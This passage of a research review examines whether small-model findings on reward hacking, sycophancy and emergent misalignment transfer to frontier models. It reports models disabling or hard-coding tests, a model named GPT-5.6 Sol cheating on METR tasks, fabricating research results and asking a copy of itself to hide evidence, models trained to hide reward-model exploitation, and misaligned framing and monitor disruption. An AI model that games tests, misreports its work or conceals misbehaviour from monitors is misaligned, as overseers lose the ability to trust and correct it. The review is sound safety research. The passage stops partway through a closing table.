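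These experiments mainly show what happens when ability grows. Training pushed every agent towards whatever earned more reward, and the agents had no information about commuting or politics that might have made them prefer the intended solution. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from a highway or a piece of code, so a larger one might better recognise both that an exploit exists and that its users would object to it. The 2022 results can't show which effect is stronger, but they do show that a gradual trend across small models can end in a sudden change. Forecasting where that change happens is a problem for study design.

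### Three policy sizes and one weak verifier

The effect of size can disappear when language models replace the simulated drivers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria in each question's rubric an answer met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

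Every 25 training steps, the team checked the criteria on which the policy had just started to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. About 39% of the new credits were wrong at the first check, and this share had risen by about 25 percentage points by the end. The panel judged the larger policies' answers to be better, but the share of wrong new credits followed nearly the same pattern at all three sizes.

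Exploitation may not explain the whole rise. Once a policy reliably meets a criterion, that criterion no longer counts as newly credited, so the verifier's random mistakes can make up a growing share of the criteria that still do. There is separate evidence that quality fell, at least for the 7B policy. Its score on HealthBench, a physician-written medical test, improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between model sizes would mean little.

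The verifier mattered much more than the policy's size. When the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, between 15% and 21% of the 7B policy's new medical credits were wrong, and the share did not rise. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion.

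Even the better verifier left a gap, because the rubrics were incomplete. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained 7B model to its starting point on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the starting point on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. The trained model's answers became 2.8 times as long, more complete and less accurate. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether "real performance" means meeting the rubric or giving a good answer.

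### Image questions, where size helped

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hacking became less common as model size increased. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. (This is a separate study from the sycophancy one by Yao, Parihar and colleagues.)

The team compared several rewards. The outcome-only reward scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. The answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third reward added a keyword check for whether the response mentioned what was in the image. The team used a 235B model from the same family to judge which responses counted as hacking.

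| Measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Hacking rate, with the image check added | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Responses worse than before RL, answer-aware reward | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

With the outcome-only reward, most of the drop in hacking came between 2B and 8B, and going from 8B to 32B reduced it by less than one point. Improving the reward helped more than increasing model size, since the 4B model with the answer-aware reward hacked less than the 32B model with the outcome-only one. The image check made hacking slightly more common at every size, because models could satisfy it by naming objects without using the image properly.

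The hacking rate also misses many of the responses that training made worse. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning, but the judge classified only 18.3% of its responses as hacking. At least two-thirds of the worse responses were therefore worse for some other reason. A company that tracked only the hacking rate would greatly underestimate how much training had worsened its largest model's responses.

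The algorithm that produced less hacking also changed with model size. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a high reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% from 2B to 8B. The rate for DAPO, a variant with looser limits on how much each update can change the model, was 67.2% at 2B and 45.5% at 8B. An experiment at 2B alone would have clearly favoured GRPO, although DAPO did slightly better at 8B. Because the test used extreme rewards and only one model family, it is better evidence that rankings can change with size than that DAPO is the better choice.

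### Learning to cheat from a few examples

Editing a test takes more skill than refusing a question, and larger models often cheated this way more than smaller ones. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. The puzzle had two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or change the files so that the test passed anyway. The researchers could compute the true answer exactly, so they didn't need a judge to detect cheating.

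They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight instruction-tuned models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would have been rewarded.

The team then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they had kept only solutions that passed the test, but some of these passed because o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, contained cheating. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

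These results suggest that larger Qwen models learn more from rare examples of cheating, but they don't show that the smaller models were unable to cheat. In a follow-up, the team used only 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were dishonest. Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every mixture. The 5% mixture contained 100 dishonest examples, fewer than the original dataset had, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. The smaller dataset also gave the model less practice at solving the puzzle honestly, which may have contributed to the high cheating rate.

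The earlier training affected how models cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem to one it could solve. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained on o4-mini's examples, disabled the test. Some of the cheating carried over to other coding benchmarks. The next section discusses whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour.

The fine-tuning data is the most important part of this study for a reader who wants to apply a small-model result to a company's system. A reward that appears safe in a test on an off-the-shelf 7B model could turn out to be unsafe when a company fine-tunes on outputs from an older reasoning model. Outsiders rarely know how carefully a company has filtered those outputs.

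### Coding agents with hidden tests

The studies so far trained models and observed what they learned, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested existing coding agents. The agents had to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent could see one set of tests, which checked features separately, and could revise its program repeatedly to pass them. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. The researchers called the difference between the two pass rates the reward-hacking gap.

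Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gaps between their visible and hidden scores were smaller. This trend is loose and doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and compared models from different companies. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

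The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some short programs were hard and some long ones were easy to divide into parts. Still, the largest gap for programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points, while the gap reached 100 points for some programs over 25,000 lines.

Most of these gaps did not come from cheating. In a typical failure, an agent built a database that handled each kind of query correctly but could not combine them. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent is not deliberately hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A smaller gap in stronger models is therefore mainly evidence of better engineering, and only weak evidence that those models are less inclined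 to cheat. Zhao and colleagues also report that language-model judges detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did in an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie.

One of the rare deliberate cases shows how a search procedure can favour cheating without any training. Instead of writing a compiler as asked, an agent stored the expected outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the program with the stored outputs because it scored higher on the visible tests. A company that runs many attempts and submits the one with the best score could get the same result from a model that cheats only occasionally.

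### Reward models of different sizes

The size of the reward model matters as well as the size of the policy, because a frontier company may use a larger reward model that is harder to fool. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 967 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was good, and the other had a flaw that a reward model might miss, such as an invented authority or a mistake hidden by polished writing.

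| Reward model | Size | Preferred the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |

The largest model came third. The two 8B models differed by more than 12 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst models from 3B to 20B, so developers' choices of data and base model clearly matter. The InternLM2 models are the only pair that share a name and differ greatly in size. The 20B model beat the 1.8B model by about 10 points overall but did worse on two of the three kinds of false authority, scoring 79.1% on one of them compared with the 1.8B model's 95.5%.

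This is compatible with the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models resist overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained every size on the same comparisons, while Liu and colleagues compared finished models from several developers. An outsider therefore can't infer much about a company's reward model from the model's size alone. The test also used answers written in advance, whereas a policy in training can keep generating new ones until one exploits a flaw in its particular reward model.

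### Why the trends differ

The six studies varied different things and measured different quantities, so their trends are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | As size or capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Small networks in simulations | True performance of agents trained on a flawed reward | Often worse, sometimes abruptly |
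| Mahmoud and colleagues | Policies of 7B to 32B | Share of new credits that were wrong | About the same |
| Yao and colleagues | Policies of 2B to 32B | Share of responses that a judge called hacking | Less hacking, levelling off after 8B |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models, mostly 3B to 8B | Share of attempts that cheated | More in Qwen after contaminated fine-tuning, not in Llama |
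| Zhao and colleagues | Coding agents from several companies | Visible score minus hidden score | Smaller gap |
| Liu and colleagues | Reward models of 0.6B to 20B | How often a flawed answer fooled the reward model | No clear trend |

How hacking changes with model size depends partly on the skill an exploit requires. Even a 2B model can refuse a question, so greater ability adds little to that kind of hacking, and hacking may fall if larger models are also better at the real task. Stopping a car to raise average speed is a less obvious strategy, so larger networks could find an exploit that smaller ones had missed. If an exploit is too hard for every small model in a study, the study will show no hacking at any size it tests, and that result can't be used to predict whether a frontier system will hack.

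The starting model's habits also matter. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, which may be why six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* never learned to cheat on their own. A few demonstrations gave some of them a habit that training could strengthen. The environment matters too. Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking in 78.9% of cases in Wu and Tang's experiments but stayed below 20% in the first *Countdown-Code* experiment.

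Another factor is whether the grader improves along with the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same weak verifier for all three policies, so all three could exploit the same mistakes. A company might pair a larger policy with a better verifier, which would reduce hacking, or with a cheap one to save money. On this evidence, the quality of the grader is a better guide to a company's risk than its model's parameter count.

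### GPT-5.6 Sol

Greater capability does not reliably reduce hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up for agents. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

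METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR's estimate for Sol changed enormously depending on how it scored the cheating.

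| How METR scored an attempt that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | |

Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, which is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, but this measures how well Sol can get a passing score by any means, and it is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, judging by other benchmark results and the longer trend.

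This result fits the invented example in which a capable model gets harder tasks and its gap grows. It doesn't prove that explanation, because METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The result also doesn't show how model size affects cheating, because OpenAI has not published Sol's size. It does show that the smaller gaps of stronger agents in *SpecBench* can't be used as evidence that the strongest models have stopped cheating.

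METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that the review changed none of the conclusions. A developer's review probably contributes little to an unfavourable finding that survives it, but readers can't know what other findings the company might have blocked.

### What OpenAI reported

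OpenAI's own evidence shows that the trend can depend on where people use the model. For its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI had Sol write the next response in real conversations with earlier models, to predict how Sol would behave after release. It predicted that Sol would misrepresent the work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But in simulations of coding work inside the company, Sol more often took serious actions that users had not authorized and would object to. OpenAI also saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results during internal use, though it described the absolute rates as low.

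OpenAI suspected that greater persistence was part of the cause. Its staff often ran Sol at the highest reasoning settings, and instructions to keep going seemed to make the problem worse. Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, but it also gives the model more chances to find an exploit after its honest attempts fail. A small model tested with one short attempt per question would show neither effect.

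One weakness from the rubric experiments also arises in frontier evaluation. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, because a longer answer has more opportunities to satisfy the rubric without being more useful. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a 7B model became wordier under that kind of reward. Sol did not, at least on the harder professional version of the test, where its answers were shorter than GPT-5.5's, averaging 3,228 characters against 3,818, and scored higher with and without the adjustment. Mahmoud and colleagues correctly identified a flaw in the reward, but their small experiment couldn't show whether a company that knew about the flaw would let its model exploit it.

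### Features that small experiments leave out

The most obvious gap in these studies is that none shows what reinforcement learning teaches a small model that works on long tasks. The training experiments use short ones. Mahmoud and colleagues limited each response to 2,000 tokens, and a *Countdown-Code* puzzle needs only one arithmetic expression. *SpecBench* has long tasks but involves no training. A frontier agent may work for hours and write thousands of lines, with many points at which it could get stuck or do only part of the job.

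Tools increase the number of possible exploits. In a small experiment, the researchers usually know the loophole because they built it in, so they can count every use of it. An agent with a terminal can search files, run programs and reach parts of the test environment that nobody meant it to see. Researchers may miss exploits they didn't expect, so a low measured rate of reward hacking is harder to trust. A study with only one known loophole also can't show how good a model is at finding others.

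Awareness of the grader is harder to reproduce in a small model. *Countdown-Code* shows the model the test file, whereas a frontier model may infer that a test exists without seeing one. OpenAI had another model check Sol's written reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. Such reasoning was more common in Sol than in GPT-5.5, and especially common in some tests built around impossible coding tasks, but it almost never appeared in the simulations based on real use. Behaviour in an obvious test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in real work. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or cheat because it takes the task for a toy problem.

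Future models could make the frontier evidence harder to interpret by hiding their cheating. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. But in some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, it might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. *Countdown-Code* doesn't have this problem, because the researchers can check every answer and confirm that a fall in the cheating rate is real.

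## Results tried both on open models and inside a laboratory's pipeline

Researchers have tested only a few findings on both open models and a company's own models. These tests are the most direct evidence about transfer, but none uses classic RLHF on both kinds of model. Most use RLVR, DPO or supervised fine-tuning, and several concern misbehaviour other than sycophancy, reward hacking and overoptimization. They are more useful for understanding why a result fails to transfer than for estimating how often that happens.

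### Cheating recurred, wider misbehaviour came and went

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when Claude models learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments, they began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment". Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding on four open models: Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B.

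The experiment used competition programming problems on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%, and three loopholes were left in the set-up that ran the tests. A model earned the main reward whenever the tests passed, whether or not it had solved the problem. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that mentioned them.

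When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat under most KL penalty settings. When only the documents described them, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. This may be because the Olmo models in the documents-only version had no earlier post-training, whereas OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the share of misaligned responses on four tests. The rows marked "prompt" show some of the most misaligned runs, not typical ones.

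| Model | Source of the loopholes | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
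| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Two runs of the same 7B model that differed only in random seed scored 26 points apart on the first test. The larger Olmo model was more misaligned than the smaller one when the prompt described the loopholes but less misaligned when the documents did, so the experiment shows no clear trend with size. The 7B model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in comparison runs with the loopholes closed, which makes its increase less certain than the 32B model's.

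The published averages also look too low. For the first Olmo 7B run with documents, Golechha and colleagues give an average misalignment score of 12.8%, but the four rates in the table average about 19%. Their averages match the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because they still counted the two dropped tests as zeros. This doesn't affect comparisons between their own models, but it would affect comparisons with Anthropic's scores.

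Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, was enough to raise misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had seen no such effect in Claude. Golechha and colleagues trained on the documents alone, whereas Anthropic also tried mixing them with ordinary text, so the open models may have had more concentrated exposure to the documents.

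Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their models misbehaved less widely than Claude. The models may have memorised three loopholes without becoming inclined to look for ways to cheat. Open models may also connect cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as a particular assistant, so that doing something bad doesn't lead them to see themselves as bad. These ideas are untested. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, an established way of producing emergent misalignment, also raised its average score by only about 4 points, so Olmo may just be hard to shift on these tests.

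The KL penalty had effects that Anthropic's paper did not describe. With a higher penalty, models often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat anyway. They also showed less misalignment beyond the cheating itself than models that reasoned openly about the loophole. These results come from very few runs, and the misalignment may only have been harder to see. If they hold up, a setting that companies seldom disclose affects both the behaviour and an outsider's ability to detect it.

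Golechha and colleagues also tried one of Anthropic's remedies, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable so that a model which cheats isn't also learning to disobey. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that this reduced the wider misalignment in Claude. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times with different wording in the prompt, from requests to cheat to warnings against it. The model learned to cheat every time, soonest when asked to, but the effect on misalignment was less clear than in Anthropic's study. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because each wording was tested in only one run and a KL penalty probably suppressed misalignment anyway.

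All of this is RLVR, so it bears on reward hacking and hardly at all on what a learned reward model does to flattery.

### A copy of Anthropic's reward-bias model

In the case most closely related to RLHF, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model at Anthropic to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct so that outsiders could study it.

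They first trained Llama on documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of an answer. Next they sampled several answers to each prompt in a large set, and had a classifier score each answer by how many of the relevant biases it exploited. They used DPO to make the two highest-scoring answers more likely than the two lowest. They left five of the biases out of this stage to see whether the model would exploit those as well. A last round of DPO taught the model not to reveal its aim.

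After DPO, the Llama model exploited both the biases it had been trained to exploit and the five that its training text had only described. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers generalised less well to those five.

Some of the detection results did not carry over. Two questioning techniques that had occasionally exposed the original model's hidden aim almost never worked on the final Llama version. Examining the Llama model's internal activity was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active where the model exploited a bias, but they did not run a new contest to test whether it would help a team of auditors.

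The behaviour was easier to reproduce than the ways of detecting it, probably because the researchers were training for the behaviour and could measure it as they went. How easily an auditor could detect it was a by-product of the training method. Marks and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while Sheshadri and colleagues used only DPO. Rankings of auditing techniques on such a replica are therefore likely to depend on how it was trained to conceal the behaviour.

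The replication is about RLHF but does not closely reproduce it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a reward model on human comparisons, and the model learned about the biases by reading about them. The replication shows what a model might do once it has learned how its reward model errs, but not whether it would learn this through ordinary RLHF.

### Alignment documents before and after reasoning training

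A result can also be found first on a small model and then tried at a company. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and varied only the training text about AI. One model was trained on the usual web text, and another on the same text with references to AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the usual text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems facing a difficult choice behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

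To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| References to AI removed | 31% | 22% |
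| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped far more than bad examples hurt, and the benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on the usual text. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the usual one, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate their training text.

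OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples, a second on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

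On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller and all three did much better than the 6.9B models. The effect was weaker on situations the documents had not covered, and it mostly vanished on more realistic tests. In chat, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on all but two tests, and the model trained on bad examples did better on one of those. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

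In chat, the model trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. This explanation would also help account for the odd result for bad examples in the 6.9B experiment, but neither team has tested it.

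OpenAI changed several things besides model size, so the comparison doesn't show that the finding held at 6.9B and failed because the model was larger. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented text, mostly during pretraining, while OpenAI added 340 million tokens after pretraining. Tice and colleagues' post-training had no reasoning stage, and in most of OpenAI's tests, more reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the added text did. OpenAI's realistic tests were also new. A 6.9B model might have shown no benefit on them either, so the small-model result may always have been narrower than it looked.

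OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains interested in other versions of the idea. Neither team used RLHF in the classic sense, so the lesson for RLHF is indirect. Still, a later stage of reinforcement learning can remove an effect that persisted through all earlier training, and this applies to any study that stops after DPO.

### From a recovery score of 0.97 to half a point

Anthropic ran both halves of the next case itself. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

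$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

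The results carried over unevenly even between tasks on the same small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

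The company then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training infrastructure and its own data on which chat answers are more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. In its news post, Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and say it had scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, the 0.97 method was never tried on Sonnet 4, and it is wrong to summarize the result as "from 0.97 to nothing". The two results are also in different units, since 0.78 is a share of a gap and 0.5 is a number of points.

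The technical post does explain what went wrong, and the mechanism is simple enough to show with invented numbers. The method asks the untrained strong model which answer it prefers, estimates how reliable the weak teacher's label is, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model is 90% sure of B, the combined probability of A is

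$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 21\%$$

and the method replaces the teacher's label with B. If the strong model is only 52% sure of B, the combined probability of A is 68% and the teacher's label stands, right or wrong. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct much.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge. They had asked it to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. The idea may still work at that scale, since one modest attempt is weak evidence against it. Still, they conclude more generally that their agents' ideas tended to exploit features specific to the models and data they were developed on.

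This task is related to RLHF because a company could use such a method to train a reward model with less human labour. But nobody in the study optimized a model against the resulting preferences, so the study provides no evidence about overoptimization.

### Consistency training on Gemma and Gemini

The best evidence that a remedy for sycophancy transfers comes from Google DeepMind. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested the same remedies on four open Gemma models, with 2B, 4B or 27B parameters, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model.

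Consistency training uses the model's own good behaviour as the training target. The model first answers a question without a misleading cue. The researchers then add one, such as the user saying that they like a particular wrong answer, and train the model to respond as if the cue weren't there. One version trains it to write the same text as before, and the other trains it to have similar internal activations while it reads the part of the question after the cue.

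Both versions reduced sycophancy on the open models and on Gemini, by about the same amount, with little or no loss on general knowledge questions. With the version that matches activations, Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong answer on 64% of questions, up from 49%.

The ranking of the alternatives did not carry over to Gemini. Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, using the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer to the misleading question as the rejected one. DPO was extremely effective on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but did worst of all the methods on Gemini. A university group able to train only the 2B model would have had good reason to recommend it. The cause is unknown, but it could be Gemini's size, its earlier training or how well DPO's settings suit different models.

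Gemini was a production model, but the experiment added a round of fine-tuning rather than changing Google's main pipeline. The researchers switched off Gemini's reasoning and updated only some of its weights. They measured only one kind of sycophancy, accepting a wrong answer suggested in a multiple-choice question, so the result doesn't cover flattery or giving in to objections later in a conversation. The method works only if the model behaves well without the cue. Otherwise, training it to be consistent could entrench the bad behaviour.

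### Remedies that Claude developed on small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most extensive search for remedies so far. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied random rewards.) Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed ways to train away ten failures, including sycophancy and reward hacking, working on one failure in one small open model at a time. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks, and a monitor rejected any method that used answers from a stronger model.

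Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, taking the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing one test. The researchers then repeated the training on a larger model to see whether the method still worked. The table lists five of the ten failures.

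| Failure | Model used in the search | Gap closed there | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B |
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B |

For all ten failures, the method still improved on the untreated larger model. Anthropic highlights in its summary that this held for models up to 4.7 times larger, but that ratio comes from the power-seeking test, where the larger model was Phi 14B. No model in this part of the study had more than 14 billion parameters, and the sycophancy and reward hacking tests went from 2B to 4B. Four of the ten tests moved from one model family to another, so the results support the idea that a remedy can still work when the developer changes as well as the size. However, all of the models tested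 were far smaller than frontier models.

The check on larger models has a further weakness because Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark, which the agents had never seen, both to help choose which method to rerun and to show that the method worked on the larger model. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. They did not use Petri to choose the methods, and its results also showed improvements on almost every failure at both model sizes.

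For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals built on one published idea, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, similar to Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments with PaLM. It is mildly encouraging that the agents settled on an idea first tried on much larger models. But this training closed only about a quarter of the gap, the smallest share for any of the ten failures.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important missing test, given OpenAI's experience with alignment documents, because a company might well apply such a remedy before its main reinforcement learning. The methods were mostly fine-tuning and DPO, so the results show more about how to treat a finished model than about how to run RLHF without causing the problem.

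In another experiment in the same report, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search for remedies directly on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on Petri, against 72% for the released model. This is an impressive result for automated research, at least on the ten failures the search was optimizing against. The experiment did not test whether remedies found on small models transfer, because the search ran on the large model from the beginning, as did two others on open models of 32B and 72B. It does suggest that a company with access to its own checkpoints may not need remedies from small models.

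### Which kinds of claim carried over

These cases cover five of the six kinds of claim that a small-model study can make.

| Kind of claim | What researchers tried on both sides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
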